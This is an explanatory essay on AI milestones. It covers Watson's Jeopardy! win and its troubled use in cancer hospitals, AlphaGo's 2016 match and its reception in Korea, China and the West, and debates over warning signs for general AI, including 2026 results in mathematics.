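A *Jeopardy!* clue describes a person, place or thing, and the players must name it. The first to press a buzzer answers, winning the clue's dollar value if right and losing it if wrong. Clues can be about almost anything, and many contain puns or riddles. *Building Watson* (Ferrucci, Brown and colleagues, 2010) analysed 20,000 clues and found about 2,500 types of answer, such as "country" or "film". That was too many types to prepare a list of facts for each, and Watson could look up the answer in an existing database for fewer than 2%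 of clues.

IBM already had a question-answering program, which four people had spent six years developing, but it got only 13% of *Jeopardy!* clues right. About 20 researchers then spent three years building Watson, which worked in five steps:

1. It analysed the clue to find out what type of answer it needed, and split the clue up if it contained several facts.
2. It searched a large store of texts, without using the internet, and extracted several hundred candidate answers. If the right answer was not among them, Watson had no chance.
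3. Quick tests reduced the candidates to about 100.
4. It searched again for each candidate, adding it to the words of the clue, and more than 50 scoring programs rated the evidence.
5. It merged duplicates, such as "Abraham Lincoln" and "Honest Abe", and combined the scores into a confidence for each answer. Watson had learned how to weigh the scores from old questions with known answers.

One clue was "He was presidentially pardoned on September 8, 1974", and Watson found the sentence "Ford pardoned Nixon on Sept. 8, 1974". A scorer that counts shared words can't separate Ford from Nixon, because both names are in the same sentence. Another scorer compared the grammar and scored Nixon higher, because the clue describes the person who was pardoned. The team expected every scorer to make mistakes and relied on combining their scores.

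The confidence also determined whether Watson pressed the buzzer. Suppose a clue is worth $1,000 and Watson's confidence in its best answer is p. If staying silent is worth nothing, the expected gain from answering is

1,000p − 1,000(1 − p) = 1,000(2p − 1)

This is positive only if p is above 0.5. At 80% confidence the expected gain is $600, and at 30% the expected loss is $400. The real threshold also depended on the state of the game. By 2010 Watson could attempt 70% of clues and get about 85% of those right. Ken Jennings, who won 74 games in a row in 2004, answered 62% of clues and got 92% of those right, though he also had to beat his opponents to the buzzer.

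Watson covered a huge range of subjects but did one kind of task. Its method carried over to a similar task, answering the more simply worded questions from a research competition called TREC. Watson got 51% of them right before the team adapted it and 67% afterwards. Ferrucci and colleagues admitted that this was only one experiment, but the result gave IBM a better reason for optimism than Deep Blue had. The team had already begun to adapt Watson to medicine.

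### The match

Watson played Jennings and Brad Rutter, who had never lost on the show, at IBM's research laboratory north of New York City. Ferrucci (2013), who led the project, recalled that the match ended on 14 January 2011 and aired a month later.

| Player | First game | Second game | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watson | $35,734 | $41,413 | $77,147 |
| Ken Jennings | $4,800 | $19,200 | $24,000 |
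| Brad Rutter | $10,400 | $11,200 | $21,600 |

These scores exaggerate how much more Watson knew. Jennings wrote in Slate that the fastest thumb wins more games than the fastest brain. Watson used an electromagnet to press the buzzer, which took about 10 milliseconds or less when its confidence was high, and in one round it buzzed first on 24 of the 30 clues. IBM and the show's producers had also agreed to leave out clues that used pictures or sound. Two games are also too few to measure skill, as Ferrucci and colleagues had pointed out beforehand. Their tests on more than 2,000 unseen clues are better evidence, and in those tests Watson's answers were in the same range as those of past winners.

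Watson's most famous mistake came at the end of the first game. The category was "U.S. Cities", and the clue asked for a city whose two largest airports are named after a hero and a battle of the Second World War. Both human contestants wrote Chicago, but Watson answered Toronto. The New Atlantis (2011) explained that none of the words in the clue was strongly associated with Chicago. Watson also treated the category as evidence rather than a rule, because category names on the show are often jokes. Its confidence in Toronto was only 14%, so it would not have answered an ordinary clue, but every contestant must answer the last clue of a game.

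### Overlords and a new era of computing

Jennings wrote "I, for one, welcome our new computer overlords" under his last answer, a line that Markoff (2011), in *Computer Wins on ‘Jeopardy!’*, traced to an episode of *The Simpsons*. He was joking, but he seems to have been more serious about jobs. In Slate he called himself and Rutter the first knowledge workers to lose their jobs to "thinking" machines, and was sure others would follow. He had expected Watson's tricks to be shallow, and was uneasy when IBM's programmers described a method that sounded just like his own.

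Philosophers mostly returned to the question they had asked about Deep Blue. John Searle wrote a *Wall Street Journal* article headlined "Watson Doesn't Know It Won on 'Jeopardy!'", and Warthen quoted its main argument in *Just FYI*. Searle imagined being locked in a room with boxes of Chinese symbols (the database) and an English instruction book (the program). He knows no Chinese, but by following the book he can give correct answers to Chinese questions. Searle concluded that Watson did not understand the clues either, or know that it had won. Hubert Dreyfus, who had warned of the first-step fallacy, reached a similar verdict in *Watson Still Can't Think* (Kelly and Dreyfus, 2011).

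Like his objection to Deep Blue, this did not help predict what the machine could do, since the room's answers are correct by assumption. Boris Katz, a language researcher at MIT, offered a more practical criticism in MIT Technology Review's *The Brains Behind Watson* (2011). He thought IBM had used known techniques far better than anyone else, and called the result "a great achievement". But he took mistakes like the Toronto answer as a sign that Watson was not capable of anything like human cognition.

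IBM called Watson a first step into "a new era of computing", which Melanie Mitchell later used as an example of the first-step fallacy. In 1997, IBM had answered "no" when asked whether Deep Blue used AI. The most likely reason for the change is commercial. IBM had no chess program to sell, but slides by Ferrucci (2010), also titled *Building Watson*, listed relevance to IBM's customers as one aim of the project and included health care among the uses. Another listed aim was "The Next Deep Blue". The engineers' own paper was more careful, warning that *Jeopardy!* would not settle question answering in the way that Deep Blue may have settled chess.

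### Watson in cancer hospitals

In March 2012 IBM agreed with Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York to develop a product that would analyse medical literature and help doctors choose treatments. More than 50 hospitals on five continents later had agreements to use it, according to press reports collected by Best Practice AI.

The University of Texas's MD Anderson Cancer Center began its own project with IBM that year. Their system, the Oncology Expert Advisor, was supposed to match patients to treatments and clinical trials, starting with leukaemia patients. This Week Health's *Big Data Bust* describes repeated delays and a growing list of aims, although the system only ever covered a few kinds of cancer. The hospital also switched to a new patient record system, and nobody updated the Advisor to work with it. As a result, the Advisor could not use current patient data, according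 to Open Minds' *University Of Texas Ends Cancer Collaboration Project With IBM*.

IBM ended its support for the hospital's system on 1 September 2016. The university published an audit on 31 January 2017 that put the cost at $62.1 million, including almost $40 million for IBM and more than $21 million for the consultancy PwC. *IBM Watson Lost MD Anderson, but Has Plenty of Momentum* quotes the auditors as saying that the system was "not in clinical use".

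The auditors did not examine whether Watson was good at medicine, though people often cite this audit as proof that it was bad. CIO reported that they reviewed contracts and purchasing, not the development of the system, and mainly objected that almost all the spending had gone ahead without the board's approval. Xconomy's *UT’s Lynda Chin Responds to Flap Over MD Anderson and Watson Project* reported that the university was already looking for new partners to apply "cognitive computing" to cancer, and had not ruled out IBM.

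Criticism of the treatment advice itself came mainly from the health news site STAT. Its reporters found that the product for choosing treatments cited supporting evidence but did not explain why it recommended a particular treatment for a particular patient. In July 2018 they reported on internal IBM documents that described some of the product's recommendations as "unsafe and incorrect". They also reported that its makers had trained it on hypothetical patients invented by a few doctors, rather than on real patients' records.

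On 21 January 2022 IBM agreed to sell much of its Watson Health business to Francisco Partners, an investment firm. IBM did not disclose the price, but people familiar with the deal told Bloomberg it was above $1 billion (*IBM Sells Some Watson Health Assets for More Than $1 Billion*, 2022). According to SiliconANGLE's *IBM sells assets from Watson Health business to Francisco Partners* (2022), that was roughly one year's revenue for the business, which was reportedly losing money. The sale included data sets and software for medical images. IBM kept the core Watson technology, according to Ridley's *IBM to sell Watson Health assets to private equity firm* (2022). The sale therefore shows that IBM's plans for health care had failed commercially, but the price doesn't indicate what the quiz technology was worth.

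### Why quiz skill did not carry over

Some of Watson's trouble in hospitals was ordinary, since any software will fail there if it can't read the patient records. But its design also relied on features of the quiz that clinical work mostly lacks.

A *Jeopardy!* clue contains everything the player needs, and somebody has already written the answer down, so Watson only had to find and recognise it. A doctor starts with a patient's few symptoms and has to decide what to ask and which tests to order to get enough information for a diagnosis. Watson's five steps did not include gathering this information, because they began with a finished question. The best treatment for a patient with several illnesses may also not appear in any text, so a search for candidate answers could miss it.

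Watson's confidence scores were also hard to reproduce in medicine. The team could tune them on thousands of old clues because every clue had an agreed answer. Cancer doctors often disagree about treatment, and it can take years to learn whether a choice was right. Training on invented patients avoids this problem, but the system learns to match the judgement of the doctors who invented them.

Watson could also choose not to answer. It attempted about 70% of clues and got 85% of those right, or about 60% of all clues. A doctor can't skip the hardest third of patients, and a wrong treatment does far more harm than losing a few hundred dollars on a quiz show.

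TREC had none of these difficulties, because its questions, like those on Jeopardy!, were short and had answers in the text. The successful adaptation to TREC was therefore evidence of transfer, but only to similar tasks.

### Diagnosis by language models

Sceptics could fairly conclude that Watson's win was a poor guide to its value in a hospital, and that buyers should have asked for tests on real clinical work. But Watson's difficulties did not show that computers would remain bad at medicine, since a later system with a different design might not share them.

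One such system is Microsoft's MAI-DxO. In a study published in *Science* on 22 October 2026, the system correctly diagnosed 83% of 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Physicians scored 36% with access to textbooks and online references, and 22% without. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and physicians 47%, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026).

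The test includes gathering evidence, which Watson's design left out. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier version of the test. The system sees two or three sentences about a patient, and a separate language model holds the full case file and reveals a finding only when the system asks for it. MAI-DxO has one language model play a panel of five doctors. One keeps a ranked list of the three most likely diseases, another picks tests that would distinguish between them, a third argues against the leading diagnosis, a fourth objects to wasteful tests, and a fifth checks for errors. The panel then asks a question, orders tests or commits to a diagnosis.

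Most of the skill comes from the underlying model rather than the panel. In the 2025 experiments, OpenAI's general-purpose model o3 alone got 78.6% of the cases right, at an estimated cost of $7,850 per case. The panel raised accuracy to 79.9% at $2,397 per case, or to 85.5% at $7,184. Watson's engineers had to assemble scorers and training questions for each new field, whereas o3 could already diagnose hard cases without special preparation for this test.

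Treating these scores as proof that the system is ready for patients would repeat IBM's mistake. Each case has a single published diagnosis, so it resembles a quiz question more than much of a doctor's work does. The physicians also worked alone, although in practice such cases usually go to specialists or teams. Microsoft plans a study at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, in which patients will talk to MAI-DxO and researchers will compare its assessments with physicians', but the company has not given a start date.

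## AlphaGo, 2016: one win, several public reactions

Watson's methods barely carried over from quizzes to hospitals. AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, is a better test of whether a narrow system's method can carry over, because the company kept reusing its method for ten years. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world, in March 2016. Within days, the South Korean government promised a large sum for AI research.

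### What people expected of Go

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid and try to surround more territory than the opponent. The rules are simpler than those of chess, but the game tree is far larger. Dean (2026), in *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later*, gives figures of around 250 choices a turn and around 150 moves a game. That makes 250¹⁵⁰, or about 10³⁶⁰, lines of play, compared with Shannon's 10¹²⁰ for chess. Chess players can count queens and rooks to help judge who is ahead, but Go has no similar measure, so programmers found it very hard to write an evaluation function.

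In 1997 the astrophysicist and Go enthusiast Piet Hut told a *New York Times* reporter that it might take a computer a hundred years to beat people at Go, "maybe even longer". After AlphaGo's win, the reporter recalled the remark in an article that the *Deccan Herald* reprinted.

Go programs improved a good deal after that. In August 2009 Fuego, a University of Alberta program that knew only the basic rules, had the professional Chou Chun-hsun in serious trouble in a game on a small board, as its developers recount in IEEE Spectrum's *AIs Have Mastered Chess. Will Go Be Next?* The full-sized board was still much too hard for programs. In 2014 Rémi Coulom, who wrote the leading Go program Crazy Stone, guessed that beating a top professional would take about ten more years, but it took less than two.

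Professional players remained confident until the match began, even though DeepMind had announced in January 2016 that AlphaGo had beaten the European champion, Fan Hui, by five games to none. Lee Sedol said he had heard that the program was surprisingly strong, but that he could win, "at least this time", according to the World Economic Forum's *Man vs machine* (2016). Lynn, writing when Lee was two games down, noted that the top professionals had expected an overwhelming human victory.

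Hut judged from programs that were still very weak, whereas Coulom knew in detail how the best programs worked and was still wrong by about eight years. But people remember these forecasts because they were wrong, so we can't use them to judge how well experts as a group foresaw the result. Surveys of researchers are better for that.

### How AlphaGo chose a move

AlphaGo used two kinds of neural network. A policy network gives each possible move a probability, and a value network estimates the chance of winning from a position. Dean describes how DeepMind trained them:

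1. A policy network learned to predict about 30 million moves that strong human players had made on an online server. When it simply played from these predictions, without looking ahead, it won 11% of its games against Pachi, an open-source Go program.
2. A copy of this network then played more than a million games against earlier versions of itself. After a win, the training made the moves it had chosen more likely, and after a loss it made them less likely. The improved copy won 85% of its games against Pachi.
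3. The improved copy played another 30 million games against itself. The value network saw one position from each game and learned to predict who had won. Positions from the same game look alike and share a result, so with many from each game the network might have memorised the games instead.

Arthur Samuel had to list the features his checkers program could use, and Deep Blue's team set most values by hand, but AlphaGo's networks largely learned which features of the board to use.

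AlphaGo combined the networks with a method called Monte Carlo tree search, which Go programmers had used since the 2000s. The program plays out many trial lines of moves, and spends most of its effort on those that look promising or that it has hardly explored. At each step it tries the move with the highest value of

average result so far + p × √N / (1 + n)

Here p is the policy network's probability for the move, n is how often the search has already tried that move, and N is the total number of tries from the position. The second term is a bonus for moves that the network likes and the search has neglected. This version leaves out a constant that sets the size of the bonus. With some invented numbers and N = 100, it works like this:

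| Move | Probability p | Tries n | Average result (1 = win) | Bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 79 | 0.50 | 0.06 | 0.56 |
| B | 0.02 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.70 |
| C | 0.48 | 20 | 0.40 | 0.23 | 0.63 |

The search tries B next, even though the policy network gave it a probability of only 2%. If B does badly, its average falls and the search returns to the other moves. AlphaGo plays the move it has tried most often, which may be B if it keeps doing well.

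AlphaGo scored the position at the end of each trial line by averaging the value network's estimate with the result of a game that a simpler, faster policy played from there to the finish.

AlphaGo's search chose which moves to consider using the network trained to imitate people, although a copy trained further through self-play was the stronger player. DeepMind's researchers thought the imitation network worked better in the search because people consider a wider range of promising moves.

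### The match and move 37

AlphaGo and Lee Sedol played five games in Seoul between 9 and 15 March 2016. AlphaGo won all but the fourth, and every game ended in resignation, according to Wikipedia's *AlphaGo versus Lee Sedol*. DeepMind gave the $1 million prize to charities and Go organisations, and Lee received $170,000.

The most famous move was AlphaGo's 37th in the second game. Commentators thought that no human would play it, and some took it for a mistake. DeepMind's engineers used a network that imitated human players to estimate the chance of a person choosing it, which came out at 1 in 10,000. Canaan and colleagues put the chance at about 1 in 10 million, both for this move and for Lee's 78th in the game he won. Both figures describe how rarely a strong player would choose the move, not how good it was. Lee thought about his reply for more than 12 minutes and went on to lose. He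 had assumed that AlphaGo was only calculating probabilities, but this move changed his mind. "Surely, AlphaGo is creative," he said.

Of the experts the *Washington Post* consulted, Pedro Domingos called the move creative, while Jerry Kaplan credited clever programming. Either way, the move showed that a program trained on human games can depart from human habits, because its search can override the network's initial output. A DeepMind engineer nevertheless called AlphaGo "really a very, very simple program", and Dean largely agrees, since it was built from fairly standard parts.

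### What carried over and what did not

One premise of the narrowness argument is that the machine's method does not carry over to other tasks. *Is AlphaGo Really Such a Big Deal?* (2016), an essay published two weeks after the match, accepted this premise for Deep Blue but expected AlphaGo to be different. It argued that AlphaGo had captured something of human intuition and that this would have far-reaching consequences. The argument did not depend on Go being harder than chess.

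DeepMind soon tested the premise by removing the parts of AlphaGo that were specific to Go:

| System | Year announced | Games | What people supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | 2016 | Go | the rules and millions of human moves |
| AlphaGo Zero | 2017 | Go | the rules |
| AlphaZero | 2017 | Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess) | the rules of each game |
| MuZero | 2019 | the same three games and Atari video games | results and scores, but no rules for planning ahead |

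AlphaGo Zero started with random play and learned only from games against itself. AlphaZero used the same method to learn three games. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, writes in *From games to biology and beyond* (2026) that it mastered chess within hours and beat Stockfish, then one of the best chess programs. AlphaZero used none of the chess knowledge that grandmasters and engineers had spent months putting into Deep Blue.

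AlphaZero still needed the rules to work out which position follows each move in its search. MuZero learned to predict only those consequences of its moves that affected the result, and searched through these predictions instead.

AlphaZero learned each game separately, and the network that had learned Go could play only Go. Canaan and colleagues report Gary Marcus's criticism that the system could not cope even with variations of its own game without retraining. Marcus also objected that it had not really started from nothing, since people had given it the rules and the idea of searching a tree. MuZero later learned without being given the rules, but people had built tree search into that system too.

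The premise holds for the finished program but not for the way DeepMind trained it. The learning method also proved useful outside games, though the gains Dean lists are mostly modest. MuZero's approach improved video compression control at YouTube by about 4% and memory use on computer chips by a similar amount. Versions that DeepMind adapted to particular problems, such as chip layout, sorting routines and olympiad mathematics, brought improvements of 5 to 30%.

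In all these cases a computer can score an attempt automatically, by measuring the size of a compressed video, timing a sorting routine or checking a formal proof. The system can therefore practise millions of times, as it did in Go. A hospital can't score treatments automatically, so AlphaGo's method would have met some of the same difficulties there as Watson did.

Hassabis's essay claims a wider influence for AlphaGo, extending to AlphaFold, which predicts the three-dimensional structure of proteins and won him and John Jumper a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, and to AlphaEvolve, which searches for better algorithms. Dean thinks that neither took its central idea from AlphaGo, despite the names. Dean is the more reliable source on method, because Hassabis was writing an anniversary piece for his own company. But AlphaGo may have influenced AlphaFold in another way, by convincing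 DeepMind that it was ready to work on science. Hassabis says that he knew this the moment AlphaGo won.

AlphaGo also contributed to general systems, though less directly. AlphaProof, which Hassabis calls the most direct descendant of AlphaGo's design, combined language models with AlphaZero's learning and search. Together with another DeepMind system, it reached the silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Hassabis also says that Google's latest Gemini models use some techniques from AlphaGo and AlphaZero. But language models' breadth comes mostly from training on huge amounts of text, which AlphaGo never had, so its win was at best a partial guide to how general systems would be developed.

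### South Korea

Go is part of South Korean culture, and Lee was a national hero. The South China Morning Post's *Now it's personal* recalls a headline about the "horrifying evolution" of AI, and quotes a Go correspondent who said after one of Lee's defeats that the night was very gloomy and many people drank alcohol. Maeng (2018), in *"Alphago Shock" and AI's Effect on Korean Society*, describes the match as the first time all of Korean society saw what AI could do.

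President Park Geun-hye held a hastily arranged meeting with AI experts on the Thursday after the match. She announced a council of about 20 experts and officials to overhaul the country's research, according to Herald K's *Park to set up science and technology council to overhaul R&D*. The government also promised 1 trillion won, about $840 million, for AI research over five years. GovInsider's *South Korea to spend $840 million on AI research* adds that several private companies were setting up a research centre near Seoul with government support. These announcements came only two days after the match, so it probably sped up plans that already existed.

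The South Korean government treated AlphaGo mainly as a sign that the country might fall behind. The World Bank's *What is Korea's Strategy to Manage the Implications of Artificial Intelligence?* describes a first strategy that aimed to build an AI industry, and a government promise of a broader plan for the effects on society later in the year. Pointing out that AlphaGo could only play Go would not have eased the government's worry, since a narrow machine can still show that a foreign company is far ahead. Some Koreans thought the government's money came too late. The economist Park Dae-keun told the NZ Herald that the country had not invested much in AI and was well behind others.

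Ordinary South Koreans worried more about jobs. The Korea Press Foundation asked 1,041 adults about the "fourth industrial revolution", a name for the changes that AI and related technologies would bring. SGGP's *S. Koreans worried 4th industrial revolution will threaten jobs* reports that 89.9% expected the job market to shrink and 76.5% feared for their own jobs, yet 82.6% thought the change would benefit mankind.

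The share who expected fewer jobs had risen by 24.3 percentage points in a year. The AlphaGo match may not account for most of that rise. The survey apparently dates from April 2017, so the earlier figure of 65.6% would come from just after the match, and most of the increase would have come later, as politicians and journalists kept talking about the fourth industrial revolution. This is compatible with Maeng's argument that "AlphaGo shock" and "fourth industrial revolution" were both vague enough for different groups to use for their own purposes, which helped keep the discussion going.

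Newspapers also raised many other concerns about AI. *Analysis of Subject Category on Artificial Intelligence Discourse in Newspaper Articles* (2017) sorted by subject 525 articles that two Korean dailies published between January 2016 and June 2017. The hardest issues it identified included disappearing jobs, errors and misuse of AI, and how schools should prepare children, all of which can arise from narrow systems.

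### China

Google Korea reported just after the match that tens of millions of people in China had watched it live, and that a hashtag about it had reached 200 million page views on Weibo. At least some of the reaction was calm. On the day of the first game, Zhu (2016) reported for the Chinese outlet Phoenix that scientists thought it normal for machines to surpass people. They compared AlphaGo to earlier tools, which people had always built to be better than themselves at something, to free themselves for more troublesome matters. The professional Go player Jiang Zhujiu said that AI was bound to win eventually, but he had not expected it to win the first game.

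By the end of March, a Chinese team was preparing to challenge AlphaGo, according to Fortune's *This Chinese AI Team Is Taking on Google’s AlphaGo* (2016).

The investor Kai-Fu Lee later called AlphaGo's victories China's "Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite that shocked the United States into spending heavily on science and technology in the late 1950s. The timing partly supports this, because AlphaGo beat the Chinese champion Ke Jie in May 2017 and the government published a national AI plan that July. But China was already interested in AI before these victories. Robin Li, the head of the search company Baidu, had proposed a national AI project in March 2015, and the 2017 plan would have taken longer than two months to write. AlphaGo may have helped the plan win support from officials and the public.

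### Researchers in the West

In the United States, Darwiche thought researchers had frightened the public by describing their work badly, and he wrote that public fears of superintelligence could "only be attributed" to the lack of accurate descriptions. He imagined an educated stranger on a plane asking a researcher what had happened in AI. The stranger would be impressed and satisfied to hear that computers had become better at fitting functions to data, but would start to worry about killer machines if told that somebody had discovered a new theory of the mind.

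AlphaGo was one of Darwiche's examples, because many people, including some AI researchers, thought it was simply a neural network. He answered that it combined techniques at least fifty years old, such as self-play, evaluation functions and searching a tree of moves. He credited this argument to a talk that Oren Etzioni, who led the Allen Institute for AI, gave at the University of California, Los Angeles, in the month of the match.

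Some of the reporting was bad. Canaan and colleagues found an article headed "Why is Elon Musk afraid of AlphaGo-Zero?" Its writer, who did not understand self-play, described the program as "smart and self-aware" and said that it had created an AI of its own.

But poor descriptions can't explain all of the fear. Musk and the physicist Stephen Hawking, both of whom Darwiche quotes, gave their warnings in 2014, before AlphaGo existed. And an accurate description isn't always reassuring. If fairly standard techniques can beat a world champion once a company applies enough computing power and engineering, other hard problems may be solvable without any new theory of the mind.

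Darwiche also left open whether a neural network could play Go well without search, and thought it would be quite interesting if one could. A few months later, AlphaGo Zero's network did so, playing nearly as well as the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Fan Hui.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned of the dangers of advanced AI, took the opposite view from Darwiche. In January 2016, after Fan Hui's defeat was announced, he wrote that AlphaGo's win, unlike Deep Blue's, was a sign that little time remained before general AI. He was alarmed that a learning system had become so strong at Go about ten years sooner than expected. This suggested to him that human intelligence might be less complicated than people had supposed, and that existing algorithms already captured some of its foundations. He did not think that AlphaGo itself was dangerous or that its particular method would lead all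 the way to general AI.

AlphaZero and MuZero support part of this, because they showed that the learning method was not specific to Go. The argument from speed is weaker. University researchers and hobbyists had written most earlier Go programs, whereas DeepMind had Google's money and computers, so some of the jump came from a sudden increase in effort. Yudkowsky also said he had named strong play by a neural network as a warning sign beforehand, but only in private, so outsiders can't check what he said it would mean.

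British surveys give no sign of general panic, but they can't show whether the match changed anyone's mind. On 18 March, YouGov (2016) described AlphaGo's win to 5,018 adults and asked whether they were more excited or afraid about the future of AI. The answers split almost evenly three ways, at 31%, 32% and 37%. *AlphaGo and AI Fears* (Conn, 2016) cites a British Science Association survey in which 60% feared that AI would take over jobs and 36% that it would destroy humanity. The association published it in the week the match ended, so many respondents probably answered before they knew the result.

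### The White House report

The US government's fullest response to the progress of those years was a National Science and Technology Council report published in October 2016. The council cited a "broad chasm" between narrow and general AI as a reason to keep worries about superintelligence separate from current policy. It counted playing strategic games among the successes of narrow AI.

This was not an argument for ignoring safety. Darwiche noted that the report used the word "safety" dozens of times, and he credited the initiative with raising awareness of it. The distinction between narrow and general AI allowed the council to address the risks of existing systems, such as self-driving cars, without taking a position on superintelligence.

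The council also argued that the government should do almost the same things in the near term whether or not the long-term fears were justified, because dealing with current problems of safety, security and privacy was the best preparation for larger ones. That advice is reasonable if the larger problems resemble the current ones and arrive slowly, but it would be poor if general AI needed many years of preparation of a kind that nobody would undertake for a self-driving car.

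The council's remark that efforts to expand narrow solutions had made little headway was fair in 2016, but it became less accurate as AlphaZero and MuZero soon extended one such solution from a single board game to dozens of games. Neither system was close to general, but the method was spreading much faster than the field's history had suggested. The council could have treated these systems as a reason to re-examine its forecast.

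### Ten years later

In his anniversary essay of March 2026, Hassabis treats the match as the beginning of the modern era of AI and says that general AI is on the horizon. He also admits that AlphaGo found a new idea within Go with Move 37 but could not do what he considers true invention, which would be to create a game as deep and elegant as Go itself. This is a useful test because he set it before any machine had passed it, though people would have to agree on what makes a game deep.

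Lee has never quite accepted that humanity lost. At the closing ceremony in 2016, he said that the match had shown his own weaknesses, "but not the weakness of humanity". He retired from professional play in 2019 and now teaches at UNIST, a South Korean science university. In a comment that DeepMind published with Hassabis's essay, he calls AlphaGo a "roadmap from the future" and says it proved that the era of AI was close. *I Too Lost My Job to AI* (Yeon, 2026) reports that in August 2026 he described himself as someone who had lost his job to AI, but said there was no need to panic.

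Lee also still thinks of AI as narrow in some respects. According to Seoul Shinmun's *Lee Sedol on the Tenth Anniversary of the AlphaGo Match* (2026), he said in July that AI has overwhelming ability within limited areas, while people set the direction. Although Go programs are now available to every player, in his experience they have widened the gap in skill, because the best players have learned the most from them.

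## Mathematics in 2026: what happened when warning signs named in advance arrived

Critics of Deep Blue and AlphaGo mostly gave their reasons after the machine had won, so it's hard to know whether any result would have changed their minds. A few people did commit themselves beforehand, some by naming events that would justify alarm and one by arguing that no event would ever persuade everybody. Several of the named events happened in the second half of 2026, most of them in mathematics.

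### Yudkowsky's claim that no alarm would sound

In October 2017 Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in *There’s No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* that people would not agree that general AI was close until somebody had built it. He began with a 1968 experiment by the psychologists Latané and Darley, who asked students to fill in a questionnaire and then let smoke into the room. Students responded 75% of the time when alone, but only 10% of the time when sitting with two actors who pretended not to care. In five of eight groups of three students, nobody reacted, even when the smoke made them cough.

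Yudkowsky explained this by saying that people are more afraid of looking foolish than of the fire. Smoke under a door is better evidence of a fire than an alarm is, since most alarms are false. But people can leave without embarrassment when an alarm sounds, because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it. He expected AI to produce plenty of warning signs, but none that would work like an alarm.

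He also gave a reason why people would be able to dispute every sign. We are bad at guessing how hard a task is for a machine, so the first impressive feats will tend to be the ones whose difficulty we most overestimated. He thought Deep Blue's win mostly showed that chess was easier than it looked. He took AlphaGo more seriously, but people could still say that Go was also easier than it looked. This is a better argument than the sceptics usually made, because it gives them a reason to discount a success without changing their standard afterwards.

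As an example, Yudkowsky imagined a flood of research papers in which AI met deep and frightening challenges at an increasing pace. Some sober people might then suggest that general AI was perhaps 15 years away, while others would still object that no AI was writing computer science papers. He called this scenario "implausibly specific" and said he had made it up.

The essay's forecast that people will go on disagreeing is hard to get wrong, so the essay is more useful as advice against waiting. Yudkowsky borrowed the computer scientist Stuart Russell's example that if astronomers saw an alien fleet due to land in thirty years, people would start preparing at once. One reader answered that fire alarms work partly because schools drill children to obey them. By that reasoning, people could choose a somewhat arbitrary event in advance and practise responding to it.

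### Etzioni's canaries

In a 2020 article, *How to know if artificial intelligence is about to destroy civilization*, Oren Etzioni named four signs that would show that human-level AI was approaching. He called them canaries, after the birds that warned miners of bad air, and did not include wins at games. AI has since made a lot of progress on all four, but none has fully settled whether human-level AI is approaching.

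| Etzioni's sign | State in late 2026 | Has it arrived? |
|---|---|---|
| AI formulates its own learning problems | AI writes most of the code at leading companies, but people still steer most of the work | partly |
| Self-driving cars | driverless taxis carry paying passengers in several American cities, within set areas | largely |
| AI doctors | AI beats physicians at diagnosing written cases, but does not practise medicine alone | partly |
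| Limited versions of the Turing test, such as Winograd schemas | language models pass easily | yes |

A Winograd schema is a sentence with an ambiguous pronoun, such as "The trophy didn't fit in the suitcase because it was too big." The machine has to work out what was too big. If "big" becomes "small", the answer changes from the trophy to the suitcase. A person can tell this because they know how objects fit into containers.

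AI was already close to passing this test when Etzioni named it as a warning sign. A commenter on *Response to Oren Etzioni*, a critic's reply on the forum LessWrong, pointed out that the language model GPT-2 had raised the best score from 63% to 71%, against about 92% for people. Researchers at Etzioni's own Allen Institute for AI had by then reached 90.1% with another model, according to their paper *WinoGrande*. They suspected that models were exploiting quirks in the wording, so they built a harder set of questions. That was a fair response, since a short fixed format is easy to game, but it also meant that nobody treated the high score as a warning.

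The sign about learning problems is the most valuable of the four because both sides agreed beforehand on what it would mean. People normally decide what a machine learning system should learn, from which data, and what counts as success. The critic in *Response to Oren Etzioni* accepted that human-level AI would probably be very close once AI could make these decisions unaided, but doubted that it would happen within ten years. According to Decrypt's October 2026 report *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, about 88% of code changes at Google DeepMind still needed a person to steer or contribute. Code changes are a rough stand-in for framing a research problem, but the figure suggests that this warning sign has only partly arrived.

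Etzioni expected ample time between a warning sign and human-level AI to design off-switches and decide what AI must never do. A poster on the Effective Altruism Forum, in *New article from Oren Etzioni*, noted that anyone who expects a shorter gap should start worrying much sooner. The poster compared Etzioni's plan to cutting the budget for disease control until an epidemic begins. Etzioni's argument needs estimates of the gap and of how long the preparations would take, but he gave neither.

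*Artificial Canaries* (Cremer and Whittlestone, 2024) proposes a more systematic way to choose warning signs. Experts name milestones and draw a diagram of which ones lead to which. To draw it, they have to say why each milestone matters, which Etzioni mostly left to intuition in his list.

Mathematics was not on Etzioni's list, though others had proposed it as a warning sign. *What is an “AGI fire alarm”?*, an entry in an AI safety FAQ, gives a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad as a typical example of a possible alarm. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that standard in July 2025, but there was still no general agreement that human-level AI was near.

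### The results

Unlike olympiad problems, research problems have no known answers and are not suited to school students, even talented ones. In August 2026 OpenAI announced new results on ten major open problems. *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, by thezvi, reports that the company put the total cost of finding the solutions at roughly $2,000.

On 8 September OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute had offered $1 million each. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. Mathematicians had wondered for roughly 90 years whether a smooth flow in three dimensions can break down, so that the equations give infinite speeds. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced that a flow under a smooth outside force can, and gave a proof in Lean, a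 language in which a computer checks every step. In November Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, with much help from AI, proved that a flow can break down without such a force, as the mathematician Terence Tao reported that month.

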